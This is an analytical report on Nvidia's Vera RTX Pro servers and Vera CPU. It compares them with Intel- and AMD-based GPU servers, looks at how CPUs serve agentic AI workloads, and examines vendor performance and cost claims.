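# Nvidia's Vera RTX Pro servers and the challenge to Intel and AMD in enterprise computing

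## Host processors, x86 and Arm, and the RTX Pro line before Vera

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced the Vera RTX Pro Server, a computer for corporate data centers, in Washington on 1 December 2026. The server pairs Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), which do the heavy arithmetic of AI and simulation, with Vera, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that Nvidia also designs. Dell, HPE, Cisco, Lenovo and other manufacturers already sell similar machines under the name RTX Pro, but with CPUs from Intel or AMD. *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026), published in the trade publication CRN, reports that the new servers should arrive in the first half of 2027 and will bring new competition for both companies. The importance of that competition depends on what the CPU does in such a machine and how hard it is to move a company's software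 to a different kind of CPU.

### What the host CPU does

A GPU server needs a host CPU to run the operating system and ordinary programs, handle network and storage traffic, and send the GPUs their work piece by piece. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes this work for servers that run large language models. The CPU receives and schedules requests, and splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model reads. It also launches kernels, the small programs that a GPU executes, and has to step in at least once for every token the model produces. If a launch is late, the GPU sits idle. GPUs that share a model exchange results at fixed points, so one late launch delays the whole group.

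To measure this effect, Chung and colleagues ran three models on four or eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs and varied only the number of CPU cores, the independent processing units inside a CPU. With one more core than there were GPUs, many runs timed out. Ample cores cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. The experiment did not compare different makes of CPU. The highest setting was eight cores per GPU. One of their test systems, a complete RTX Pro machine with eight GPUs and two Intel Xeon processors, already has that many. The slowdowns mainly affect customers who rent part of a server and get too few cores with it.

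Agents add a second kind of CPU work. An agent is an AI model that calls tools, reads the results and continues until it has finished a task. Suppose a company asks one to fix a bug. The CPU turns the request into tokens and the GPUs run the model. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command to run the program's tests. The agent framework, an ordinary program on the CPU, parses that request, starts a process inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that keeps the agent's code from doing damage), runs the tests and collects the output. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model for the next step. Database queries and document searches work the same way. While the tool runs, the GPUs have no work to do on this task, but they can work on others.

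GPUs can keep their earlier work on a conversation in memory and process only the few hundred new tokens, but in common serving software the CPU must tokenize the entire text again at every turn. Chung and colleagues found that tokenizing took up to about 80% of the wait for the first token with the longest conversations and the largest batches.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, timed 144 runs of programming tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a 24-core Intel machine. A task typically took five to eleven minutes. The model accounted for 40–45% of that time, tools for 13–24%, and starting the sandbox and the agent for most of the rest. Although more than half of the time went on work outside the model, CPU load averaged only 13.2% of a single core with one model and 7.6% with another, and a server full of such agents would run out of memory long before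 it ran out of CPU capacity.

Other agents depend on the CPU far more. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tested five kinds of agent on two machines. One had an Intel Xeon and the same RTX Pro 6000 GPU as the RTX Pro servers, and the other had Nvidia's older Grace CPU and its faster H200 GPU.

| Agent's task | Step | Share of total time, Xeon and RTX Pro 6000 | Share of total time, Grace and H200 |
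|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115 GB document collection | Document search on the CPU | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Writing code | Running the code on the CPU | 25–38% | up to 65% |
| Solving math problems with an outside calculator service | Running the model on the GPU | about 88% | 77% |

A faster GPU shortens the time spent running the model, so the CPU's work takes up a larger share of the total. Two of the researchers work at Intel, which has an interest in the finding that CPUs matter, though Nvidia now has the same interest.

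A faster CPU would not necessarily shorten the CPU's share of the time in proportion. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on an Intel desktop chip and raised its cores' clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz, or 2.2 times the original speed. With the GPU's time subtracted, the median task ran 1.15 times as fast. With eight agents running at once, which is closer to how a company would load a server, the speedup was 1.34 times, still well below the increase in clock speed.

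### x86, Arm and why programs do not simply move

A CPU's instruction set is the fixed set of basic operations it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or copying a value from memory, together with the binary codes that stand for them. Algorithmica's *Instruction Set Architectures* compares it to the interface between two pieces of software. Engineers can redesign the inside of a chip, and old programs will still run as long as the chip interprets the same codes. Intel and AMD server processors share the x86 instruction set, so a company can replace an Intel server with an AMD one and keep its software.

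Arm is a different instruction set from x86. The company Arm licenses it, along with finished processor designs, to firms that build their own chips. Red Hat's *ARM vs. x86* states that Arm computers and those with Intel or AMD processors are not interchangeable. A University of Illinois course text notes that x86 tends to add one number into another (x += y), while Arm tends to name a separate place for the result (x = y + z). The binary codes also differ, and an Arm chip cannot run an x86 program directly.

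Programmers rarely write these codes by hand. They write source code in a language such as C++, and a compiler turns it into instructions for one instruction set. Moving a program to Arm means recompiling it and every library it uses for Arm, then testing the result. This requires the source code, so a company that bought the program from a supplier usually has to wait for the supplier to offer an Arm version. Scripts in a language such as Python are easier to move because the same script works wherever there is a Python interpreter, but the interpreter and any compiled libraries the script uses must exist for Arm. Code for the GPU uses a separate instruction set, which stays the same whichever CPU the server has.

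The alternative is binary translation, in which software converts x86 instructions into Arm ones, either beforehand or while the program runs. Translated programs run somewhat slower, and translation rarely covers everything. The best-known example is Rosetta, which lets Apple's Arm-based Macs run programs built for its Intel-based ones. According to Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment*, Rosetta does not translate kernel extensions, which are add-ons to the core of the operating system, or apps that create virtual x86 computers. It also doesn't support AVX512, a group of x86 instructions that process many numbers at once. Few laptop owners will notice, but similar gaps would be serious for companies, which run a great deal of their server software on virtual x86 computers.

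### Who makes and sells a server

Nvidia designs the GPUs and much of what surrounds them, but corporate customers mostly buy the finished server from an OEM, a manufacturer such as Dell or HPE that sells complete machines under its own name. OEMs can base these servers on MGX, a modular reference design that Nvidia introduced in 2023. At the launch, Nvidia listed 1U, 2U and 4U cases (one rack unit, or U, is 1.75 inches high) and a choice between its own CPUs and x86 ones. The manufacturer picks a combination, builds and tests the machine, and supports it afterwards. Nvidia estimates that the shared design saves system builders $2–4 million in development costs per platform, and they can certify it once for the full set of Nvidia software.

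Nvidia now lists Grace, Vera, x86 and other Arm processors as options for MGX, so changing the host CPU is much less work for a manufacturer than designing a new server from scratch. The difficulty is with the customer's programs.

A system integrator often works between the OEM and the customer, advising on what to buy, installing it and keeping it running. Integrators hear customers' objections first, so their accounts are useful evidence in this dispute, though they also earn money on what they sell.

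### The RTX Pro servers of 2025

Nvidia unveiled the RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs in March 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). It introduced the RTX Pro servers in May at the Computex trade show in Taipei, where it said they could run "virtually every enterprise workload". In August it added models in the 2U height, which companies buy most, to a range that already included a 4U server with eight GPUs.

Nvidia was targeting companies that were replacing old servers. Businesses buy millions of ordinary CPU servers a year, and Nvidia wanted the next ones to contain GPUs, which could take over data analytics, simulation, video processing and rendering as well as run AI models. It claimed up to 45 times the performance of a 2U server without GPUs. Anne Hecht, a senior director at Nvidia, described the same figure as the average across the company's tests, which is a much stronger claim. Both claims use a server without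 GPUs as the baseline, so neither shows which host CPU works best.

RTX Pro servers differ from Nvidia's flagship products in cooling and power. The GB200 NVL72 is a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Grace CPUs that works as one computer. It draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which few corporate data centers can supply. RTX Pro servers are air-cooled and use far less power, so they can run in the data centers companies already have.

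The RTX Pro servers before Vera also worked with the software that companies already had. StorageReview's *NVIDIA RTX PRO Servers Gain Broad Enterprise Adoption* noted that they used x86 processors and supported Windows, Linux and the leading hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines. Buyers could therefore treat the GPUs as an addition to a kind of server they already knew.

Craig Weinstein, who runs Nvidia's sales through partner firms in the Americas, called the line the "largest scale-out opportunity" he had seen in nearly ten years at the company. Scaling out means adding capacity with many separate servers instead of one bigger machine. CRN Asia's *Nvidia channel chief calls RTX Pro Servers its ‘largest scale-out opportunity’* gives his two reasons. A large number of CPU servers were due for replacement after the pandemic, a market he valued in the billions of dollars. The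 new machines could also go into a customer's existing data center without more electricity, at a time when power was scarce. Hecht said that Nvidia was aiming at the world's 3,000 largest companies.

These sales forecasts came from Nvidia itself, and some of its partners were less optimistic. Bob Venero, who heads the reseller Future Tech Enterprise, saw a "tremendous opportunity" but expected plenty of work to stay on CPUs. A director at another partner firm, who spoke anonymously, suspected that Nvidia was acting defensively because companies had begun to run AI models on CPUs alone, and that it wanted its GPUs and software in those data centers before the practice spread.

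The 2025 servers all had Intel or AMD processors, but they could also greatly reduce the number of CPUs the two companies sold. Hecht's example of the savings was a customer who goes from a few hundred servers to a handful.

### From Grace to Vera

Nvidia was by then already a large maker of CPUs. Its previous server processor, Grace, has 72 cores designed by Arm, and Nvidia had shipped nearly 2.5 million Grace chips by the end of May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Most of them probably went into systems with Nvidia GPUs, but in July Roach (2026) reported Nvidia's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of standalone Grace servers, which run without GPUs. *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Meta's order as the first large deployment of Grace alone and cites up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads. This is good evidence that Nvidia's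 CPUs can do general server work on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that they would suit an insurer or a hospital, because Meta writes much of its own software and can recompile it for Arm.

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself, and still uses the Arm instruction set. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026) covered the technical presentation in March. Nvidia hand-delivered the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle in May, and brought one to Amazon's cloud division in August.

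In 2026 Nvidia offered Vera in several forms. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 rack, each Vera is the host for two of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs and shares memory with them. A separate liquid-cooled rack holds up to 256 Veras and no GPUs. Nvidia rates it for more than 22,500 sandboxes or similar environments at once, or one per core. Quartz reported in July that customers could also buy Vera as a standalone chip or in a two-chip server, and that HPE planned a Vera server, the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12, for the fall. In November Nvidia added a rack of 192 Veras for scientific computing.

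By December, Nvidia had already delivered individual Vera servers to AI laboratories and cloud companies, though not to the ordinary businesses that buy from Dell or HPE. Martin's statement that month that Vera had so far been available only in two rack-scale products, the NVL72 and the CPU rack, is therefore too narrow. No Vera system on sale in 2026 combined the processor with RTX Pro GPUs in a standard air-cooled server, the combination that Nvidia announced in December.

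## The servers announced in December 2026

Martin reports that the Vera RTX Pro servers will come in standard sizes, including 2U and 4U, with two or eight GPUs per node (one server running its own operating system). The GPUs belong to Nvidia's RTX Pro Blackwell Server Edition range. Nvidia also specifies ConnectX-9 SuperNICs, which are fast network cards that link a server's GPUs to those in other servers, and the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. The DPU takes over jobs such as encrypting traffic and fetching data from storage, which would otherwise use up the host CPU's time.

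The sizes and GPU counts are familiar from 2025, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils 2U RTX Pro 6000 servers at SIGGRAPH* described x86 servers with two RTX Pro 6000 GPUs in a 2U case. The new line still uses Blackwell GPUs, although Nvidia has since moved its flagship racks to Rubin. The host CPU, its attached memory and the network hardware have changed.

Nvidia named Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo as suppliers of the systems due in the first half of 2027. Martin adds that other vendors will also sell Nvidia-validated versions.

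Martin's report on the launch contains no prices, and no model names from the four large manufacturers. Martin also notes that Nvidia's public materials did not compare the new servers with RTX Pro servers that have Intel or AMD processors. Nvidia's headline figure of up to 200 times the performance is relative to x86 servers without GPUs. A company choosing a host CPU for the same eight GPUs therefore didn't know how the options differed in price or speed.

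Two Taiwanese manufacturers did show specific models at the conference. ASUS brought the XA P8N-E2X, which Guerrero (2026) describes as a 4U server with two Vera CPUs and up to eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs in *ASUS lanza el XA P8N-E2X, servidor de IA con hasta ocho GPU Blackwell*. Giga Computing, GIGABYTE's server subsidiary, brought the XV45-VC0-AS1, which has the same combination of CPUs and GPUs. Its press release, which appears in TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server at NVIDIA GTC D.C.*, lists the parts in detail but gives no price or delivery date.

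### Inside the XV45-VC0-AS1

The two Vera CPUs have 176 cores in total, or 22 per GPU. Each core handles two threads, or streams of instructions, at a time, so the CPUs can run 352 at once. Chung and colleagues used at most eight cores per GPU in their experiments on serving language models, so a machine like this should have many left over for agents' tools or ordinary programs.

Each CPU has its own memory, and a program running on one sometimes needs data from the other's memory. A connection called NVLink-C2C carries that data at up to 900 GB/s. Nvidia rates a Vera's access to its own memory at up to 1.2 TB/s, so keeping a program's data in the memory of the CPU it runs on still helps performance, as it does in other two-processor servers.

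The system memory comes on 16 SOCAMM modules, small replaceable boards carrying LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops. Each module holds up to 192 GB, for a total of up to 3 TB, or about 17 GB for each of the 176 cores. Coding agents like those in Zheng and colleagues' tests may fill the 3 TB before all the cores are busy.

On paper, the speed of this memory is the largest difference from an x86 host. GIGABYTE's *XL44-SX2-AAS1*, the Intel counterpart of the new server, has eight memory channels per CPU, each capable of 8,000 million transfers a second. At eight bytes per transfer, the peak is 512 GB/s per CPU. Filling every memory slot slows the modules to 6,000 million transfers a second and lowers the peak to 384 GB/s. ASUS's *ESC8000A E13X*, an eight-GPU server with AMD processors, has 12 channels at 6,400 million transfers a second, which gives 614 GB/s. Vera's 1.2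 TB/s is about twice the AMD server's figure. These are all theoretical peaks, and a program that rarely waits for memory would gain little from the difference.

The eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs run the AI models and other GPU software, such as simulation or rendering. Each GPU has 96 GB of its own memory, for a total of 768 GB according to GIGABYTE's *Giga Computing Announces Worldwide Availability of Its NVIDIA RTX PRO Server* (2025). A language model stored at one byte per parameter needs about a gigabyte for every billion parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters would therefore have to be split among at least five GPUs, and spreading it across all eight would leave room for the conversations in progress.

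#### How the GPUs connect to the CPUs

The GPUs are add-in cards that connect over PCIe, which is also the standard for such cards in x86 servers. In the Intel version, they plug into a board that holds ConnectX-8 network cards with built-in PCIe switches and links the GPUs to the CPUs. Giga Computing lists a ConnectX-9 switch and a "PCIe Gen 6 switch topology" for the Vera version, which suggests the same layout with newer parts. The switches let GPUs exchange data with each other or with a network port without sending it through the CPU.

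Vera therefore loses one of its advantages in this kind of server. In the Vera Rubin racks, NVLink-C2C connects the CPU to the GPUs at up to 1.8 TB/s. In the XV45-VC0-AS1, NVLink-C2C connects only the two CPUs to each other. Supermicro's ARS-222GL-NR, a smaller server with the same CPUs and GPUs, connects CPU and GPU through a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, or 128 GB/s in total. Even if two Rubin GPUs share the 1.8 TB/s, each gets about seven times that total.

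How much this matters depends on the amount of data crossing the link. When an agent finishes running a program's tests, the CPU sends the GPUs a few hundred new tokens, which amount to a few kilobytes, and either connection moves them almost instantly. A long conversation's stored intermediate results, known as the KV cache, take longer to move. Serving software can keep the cache in system memory while a tool runs and return it to the GPUs for the next step. Returning a 40 GB cache would take about 0.6 seconds over PCIe 5.0 and about a tenth of a second over half of a Rubin rack's link. Giga Computing advertises better KV cache management as a benefit of Vera. The large, fast system memory may well help with that, but data on its way to a GPU still has to pass through a PCIe link.

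#### Network, storage and power

The server has eight network ports, one for each GPU, and each runs at up to 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). They matter when a company joins several servers to run or train one large model. A company that buys a single server for its own agents would use little of this capacity. The Intel version also has eight 400 Gb/s ports, so moving from ConnectX-8 to ConnectX-9 does not raise the port speed in this server.

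Giga Computing does not explain why it lists a BlueField-3 DPU when Nvidia specifies BlueField-4 for the line. Vera seems to work with the newer part, because Nvidia's liquid-cooled CPU rack includes 64 BlueField-4 units, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data Center Racks*. Giga Computing may have carried the older DPU over from its x86 servers, and it could still change the specification before the machine goes on sale. Buyers who want BlueField-4 will need to check each manufacturer's parts list, because the name of the line does not guarantee it.

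Each Vera server has eight bays for E1.S drives, which are slim flash drives that staff can replace while the server runs. The x86 versions take 2.5-inch drives, so a customer could not move drives between the two.

The machine has four 3,200-watt power supplies and ten fans. The Intel version has the same number of both, and one of its four power supplies is a spare. If the Vera version uses the same arrangement, it has 9,600 watts available when one supply fails. Giga Computing does not state the server's total consumption, but its rivals' specifications allow a rough estimate. ASUS allows up to 600 watts for each RTX Pro 6000, or 4,800 watts for eight. Supermicro allows up to 350 watts for each air-cooled Vera, or 700 watts for two. Together, the processors and graphics cards would use up to 5,500 watts, not counting memory, network cards, drives and fans.

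The CPUs account for about an eighth of that. Host CPUs that did the same work on half the power would cut the total by only about 6% with every GPU at full load. GIGABYTE's Intel server has the same 350-watt limit per CPU, so choosing Vera has little effect on whether an eight-GPU server fits a data center's power supply and cooling.

GIGABYTE's *XL43-ZX2-AAS1* is the AMD member of the same group. The three machines have much in common:

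| Part | XV45-VC0-AS1 | XL44-SX2-AAS1 | XL43-ZX2-AAS1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host CPUs | Two Nvidia Vera | Two Intel Xeon 6 | Two AMD EPYC 9005 |
| Memory slots | 16 (LPDDR5X) | 32 (DDR5) | 24 (DDR5) |
| GPUs | Eight RTX Pro 6000 | Eight RTX Pro 6000 | Eight RTX Pro 6000 |
| Network and switch hardware | ConnectX-9, 400 Gb/s ports | ConnectX-8, 400 Gb/s ports | ConnectX-8, 400 Gb/s ports |
| DPU | BlueField-3 | BlueField-3 | BlueField-3 |
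| Main drive bays | Eight E1.S | Eight 2.5-inch | Eight 2.5-inch |
| Power supplies | Four of 3,200 W | Four of 3,200 W | Four of 3,200 W |

Running the same agents on all three would give a fairly clean measurement of what the host CPU contributes, though the newer switch hardware would complicate it slightly. Nvidia did not include this comparison in its launch.

### Does the eight-GPU server halve the cost per GPU?

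Giga Computing claims that its design has "2x greater CapEx efficiency per GPU" than a two-GPU configuration because eight GPUs share the cost of one set of CPUs, memory and other components. CapEx, or capital expenditure, is the money a company spends on buying equipment. Giga Computing does not define its measure or identify the two-GPU configuration, but the claim most likely means that each GPU, with its share of the server, costs half as much.

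Let *H* be the cost of the host, meaning everything in the server except the GPUs, and *G* the cost of one GPU. Suppose that the host costs the same in both servers. The cost per GPU is then:

- with two GPUs: (*H* + 2*G*) / 2 = *H*/2 + *G*
- with eight GPUs: (*H* + 8*G*) / 8 = *H*/8 + *G*

The claim holds if the first is twice the second, that is, if *H*/2 + *G* = *H*/4 + 2*G*. This gives *H* = 4*G*, so the host has to cost as much as four GPUs.

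| Cost of the host | Cost per GPU with two | Cost per GPU with eight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = *G* | 1.5*G* | 1.125*G* | 1.33 |
| *H* = 2*G* | 2*G* | 1.25*G* | 1.6 |
| *H* = 4*G* | 3*G* | 1.5*G* | 2 |
| *H* = 8*G* | 5*G* | 2*G* | 2.5 |

The host could cost that much. Burke (2026) noted in *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* in June that customers faced rising memory prices, and this server can hold 3 TB of memory. Nvidia also sells Vera to server makers only in an 88-core version, so a buyer cannot save money by choosing a smaller one. With much less memory installed, though, the host would be cheaper and the ratio would fall.

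The assumption of equal hosts favors Giga Computing, because an eight-GPU server needs a bigger case, larger power supplies and more network hardware. If its host costs one and a half times as much as the two-GPU host, the cost per GPU halves only when the smaller host costs as much as eight GPUs. If its host costs twice as much, the cost per GPU cannot halve at any GPU price. But Giga Computing might be counting only the host's cost per GPU, not the GPUs themselves. With equal hosts, that cost would fall to a quarter, so "2x" would understate the saving. Nobody outside the company can check the figure without prices and a definition of what it measures.

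Companies that buy eight-GPU servers with Intel or AMD processors spread the host's cost in the same way, so the calculation is also not specific to Vera. The ratio improves as the host becomes more expensive, so a high figure would not mean that the server is cheap.

When more GPUs share a host, each also gets fewer CPU cores and less memory. In a two-GPU server with two Veras and 3 TB of memory, each GPU has 88 cores and 1.5 TB. In the XV45-VC0-AS1, each has 22 cores and 384 GB. A company that mainly wants to serve a large model would probably prefer eight GPUs. A company whose agents spend most of their time searching documents or running code, as some did in Raj and colleagues' tests, might get more from the two-GPU server despite its higher cost per GPU.

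### Other air-cooled Vera servers

Several manufacturers had announced air-cooled Vera servers with room for GPUs before Nvidia launched the Vera RTX Pro line. Nvidia said in May that two-processor, air-cooled Vera systems would be available from the fall, and named Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among the companies that would build them. Cisco was not on that list, so its inclusion in December gave corporate buyers another supplier.

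HPE (2026) announced the ProLiant Compute DL394 Gen12 on 1 June. The New York Stock Exchange was exploring its use in a joint project with HPE and the data-streaming company Redpanda. HPE's specifications describe an air-cooled 2U server with up to 3 TB of memory and space for two double-wide (two-slot) GPUs. The RTX Pro 6000 is also double-wide, but HPE does not list which GPU models the server supports.

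The closest thing to a published price is also for this server. John Carter, HPE's vice president of mainstream compute, told Burke that its price would be competitive with x86 systems and within the typical range for a standard enterprise server. Carter gave no figure, but contrasted the server with an eight-GPU cluster that only the largest customers could afford. His remark gives a rough idea of what a 2U Vera host might cost, but not a 4U machine like Giga Computing's.

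Dell had announced its first Vera servers, the PowerEdge R9822 and M9822, earlier in 2026, according to ITPro's *Dell Technologies unveils massive expansion to Dell AI Factory with Nvidia* (2026). In October it presented two machines with different model numbers, the R8822 and M9882, which the Russian trade site ServerNews covered in *Dell представила системы на NVIDIA Vera и первую стойку для инференса* (2026). The R8822 is an air-cooled server with two Vera CPUs that fits standard 19-inch racks and takes up to four double-wide GPUs. Dell planned to start selling it that month. The M9882 is a rack of 256 Vera CPUs due in the first quarter of 2027.

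In October, ASUS announced the server closest to the later Nvidia line, the XA P2N-E2, a 2U machine based on MGX with two Veras and slots for two RTX Pro Blackwell GPUs. ServerNews' *Сервер ASUS XA P2N-E2 для агентного ИИ оснащён двумя чипами NVIDIA Vera* (2026) lists up to 1.5 TB of memory, eight E1.S drives, separate slots for network cards and a DPU, and four 2,000-watt power supplies, but gives no sale date. Apart from the network hardware, which the buyer chooses, the server matches the two-GPU configuration that Nvidia announced six weeks later.

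Supermicro's datasheet for RTX Pro servers also lists a Vera machine, the ARS-222GL-NR, next to Intel and AMD models. The 2U server holds up to four RTX Pro 6000 GPUs or six of the smaller RTX Pro 4500s. Supermicro's product page marks it as "Coming Soon" and gives no release date.

| Server | GPUs | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| HPE ProLiant DL394 Gen12 | Up to two double-wide | Fall 2026 |
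| Dell PowerEdge R8822 | Up to four double-wide | October 2026 |
| ASUS XA P2N-E2 | Two RTX Pro Blackwell | No date given |
| Supermicro ARS-222GL-NR | Up to four RTX Pro 6000 | "Coming Soon", no date given |
| Vera RTX Pro line | Two or eight RTX Pro Blackwell | First half of 2027 |

Dell's server should have been on sale for at least a month by the December launch, and HPE's should have been on sale or close to it. Either Martin, who counted only rack-scale systems, overlooked these servers, or the manufacturers were running late. The planned dates do not show which happened, and neither company's announcement shows that a customer has received a machine.

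If Dell kept to its schedule, a company may have been able to buy an air-cooled server with both Vera and RTX Pro GPUs before the December launch, though Nvidia would not have validated it as part of the RTX Pro line. The eight-GPU version is more clearly new, since the other four servers in the table hold at most four RTX Pro 6000s each.

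## Nvidia's case for its own processor beside its GPUs

Nvidia sells the GPUs in an RTX Pro server whichever company makes the host CPU, so customers need a reason to buy Vera as well. Nvidia argues that agents keep switching between the model and ordinary programs. An agent cannot take its next step while the CPU is compiling code or searching documents, and the GPUs, the most expensive chips in the server, may sit idle during that time. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed* reports Nvidia's estimate that one session can pass between GPU and CPU hundreds of times, so short delays add up.

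Nvidia blames the lack of suitable processors on cloud companies, which rent out CPUs by the core. Chipmakers responded by putting more cores on each chip, sacrificing the speed of each core. More cores let a server run more agents at once, but they don't speed up a single test run that an agent is waiting for. Nvidia wants buyers to compare CPUs by "tokens per dollar", the model output that a whole data center produces for its cost, instead of cores per dollar. On that measure, a more expensive CPU can pay for itself by getting more work out of the GPUs.

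### How much time a faster CPU saves

In a hypothetical example, an agent's task takes 6 seconds of model work on the GPUs and 4 seconds of tool work on the CPU, one after the other, for a total of 10 seconds. If the CPU becomes *s* times as fast, the task takes 6 + 4/*s* seconds. A CPU 1.5 times as fast cuts the total to about 8.7 seconds, a saving of 13%, and one twice as fast cuts it to 8. No CPU can bring it below 6 seconds, because the GPU work still takes that long.

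The saving depends heavily on how the 10 seconds divide:

| CPU work in a 10-second task | Total with a CPU 1.5 times as fast | Total with a CPU 1.8 times as fast | Total with an infinitely fast CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 9.3 s | 9.1 s | 8 s |
| 4 seconds | 8.7 s | 8.2 s | 6 s |
| 8 seconds | 7.3 s | 6.4 s | 2 s |

Nvidia claimed in March that Vera ran agents' tools up to 1.5 times as fast as x86 processors, and by July it claimed 1.8 times. The time that real agents spend running tools varies widely, from little in Zheng and colleagues' coding tasks to a great deal in Raj and colleagues' document searches.

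The table applies Amdahl's law, which Nvidia cites in Vera's favor. The law also limits how much Vera can speed up an agent that spends most of its time running the model.

### When the GPUs have other work

In the first example, the GPUs are busy for 6 seconds out of 10, and the faster CPU raises their busy time from 60% to 69%. This simple argument about idle GPUs holds for a server that runs one agent at a time. Nvidia concedes that a GPU in a fully subscribed data center "does not wait through those gaps" and takes up other users' requests instead. Each user still gets an answer 1.3 seconds sooner, but the GPUs complete no more tasks because they were already busy.

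Nvidia argues that a faster CPU helps even then, because a waiting conversation's KV cache takes up GPU memory. The longer a tool runs, the more likely the serving software is to evict the cache to make room for another conversation. The GPUs may then have to process the whole conversation again when the tool finishes.

Suppose a server's eight GPUs work on 60 conversations at once and each task needs 6 seconds of GPU time, so the server completes ten tasks a second. If each task also needs 4 seconds of CPU work, another 40 conversations are waiting for their tools at any moment. The faster CPU cuts that number to about 27. If each conversation's cache takes 4 GB, the caches need 400 GB in total with the slower CPU and 347 GB with the faster one. Giga Computing's server has 768 GB of GPU memory. A 400 GB model would leave 368 GB for the caches, so some would have to be evicted with the slower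 CPU but not with the faster one.

The gain depends on these numbers falling on either side of the limit. With caches of 3 GB, everything would fit in both cases and the GPUs would gain nothing. Keeping waiting caches in system memory would also avoid the recomputation, and a PCIe 5.0 link could return 4 GB in about 0.06 seconds. Eviction slows servers most when they are short of GPU memory and have to recompute what they delete.

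The same example also supports Nvidia's case for faster cores. If each tool uses one core, ten tasks a second keep only 40 of the 176 cores in Giga Computing's server busy, so faster cores would help but additional ones would not.

Nvidia's last argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. A model that is learning to program writes code on the GPUs, and CPUs run the code to test it. Training follows a schedule, so results that arrive too late do not affect the next update. In Nvidia's illustration, an ordinary CPU might complete 45% of the tests in time and a Vera up to 85%. Giga Computing advertises its server for reinforcement learning, but this argument does not apply to a company that only runs finished models.

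### Inside the Olympus core

A processor core runs through several billion cycles a second. Engineers can make it faster by raising that number, the clock speed, or by having it complete more instructions in each cycle. Nvidia concentrated on the second approach. It argues that a higher clock speed alone does little for agents' programs, which often pause at a decision point or to wait for data. It says its Olympus core completes up to 50% more instructions per cycle than Grace's cores.

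GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, a reprint of Nvidia's white paper, says each Vera core can decode ten instructions per cycle, working out what operation each binary code stands for. This is easier on Arm than on x86, where instructions vary in length, because Arm instructions have a fixed length and the core knows where each one starts. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Vera’s High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* counts four decoders per thread in AMD's Zen 5 core, which also stores about 6,000 decoded operations for reuse. A large program that jumps around, such as a compiler, will often need instructions that aren't stored there, so the core has to decode them. Ten decoders are not unusual for an Arm core, however, since Arm's own Neoverse V3 has the same number.

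Programs jump around at branches, the points where they choose what to do next. Waiting for each choice would waste many cycles, so a core predicts the outcome and continues, discarding the work if the prediction is wrong. Python scripts cause many branches because the interpreter has to pick the right routine for every operation. Olympus has what Nvidia calls a neural branch predictor, which learns longer patterns than conventional predictors do, and it can follow two jumps per cycle.

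Olympus is also designed to keep working while it waits for data from memory. It looks ahead for instructions that don't depend on the missing data and runs them first. Another circuit, the graph prefetcher, handles two-stage lookups. In a document search, for example, the core may have to read an index entry to find a passage's location. The prefetcher detects the pattern and requests later passages before the program does.

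Running two threads per core is common in x86 servers but not in Arm's high-performance designs. An agent's sandbox might use one thread for its main program and the other for logging and network traffic. In conventional designs, both threads compete for the same parts of the core, so a busy thread can slow the other. Nvidia divides more of those parts between the two threads, a method it calls Spatial Multithreading. This should make response times steadier, though the two threads still share the core's capacity.

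### The fabric and the memory

All 88 cores sit on one piece of silicon. A network called the Scalable Coherency Fabric, which carries up to 3.4 TB/s, connects them to 164 MB of shared cache (small, fast memory on the chip) and to the memory controllers. AMD's server chips consist of several smaller pieces, or chiplets, and data moving between cores on different chiplets travels farther. Nvidia calls the resulting delay a "chiplet tax".

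Limited bandwidth between cores probably slows most programs only slightly. As xpu.pub notes, it matters mainly to unusual applications that spend much of their time coordinating many threads. Separate sandboxes need little coordination, but the fabric could still help them by giving every core good access to memory, which xpu.pub considers a more common constraint.

Vera's memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s, divided among its 88 cores, comes to about 13.6 GB/s per core, which Nvidia rounds up to 14. In Nvidia's own test, each Vera core achieved 12.7 GB/s, compared with 3.1 GB/s per core for an x86 processor.

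Memory bandwidth per core matters when many sandboxes run at once. One busy core can use far more than its share while the others are doing little, but 88 agents that all search large files at the same moment have to split the total. If each reads 7 GB, the job takes at least half a second on Vera, no matter how fast the cores are. The limit would have little effect on programs whose data fits in the caches.

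Nvidia's fourfold advantage per core overstates the difference for a fixed number of agents. The main chip Nvidia compares against, AMD's EPYC 9755, has 128 cores and a theoretical peak of 614 GB/s, or 4.8 GB/s per core. If it ran the same 88 sandboxes, 40 cores would be free and each sandbox could have about 7 GB/s. The search would take one second, compared with half a second on Vera. That twofold difference is still large, but it applies only to programs limited by memory bandwidth.

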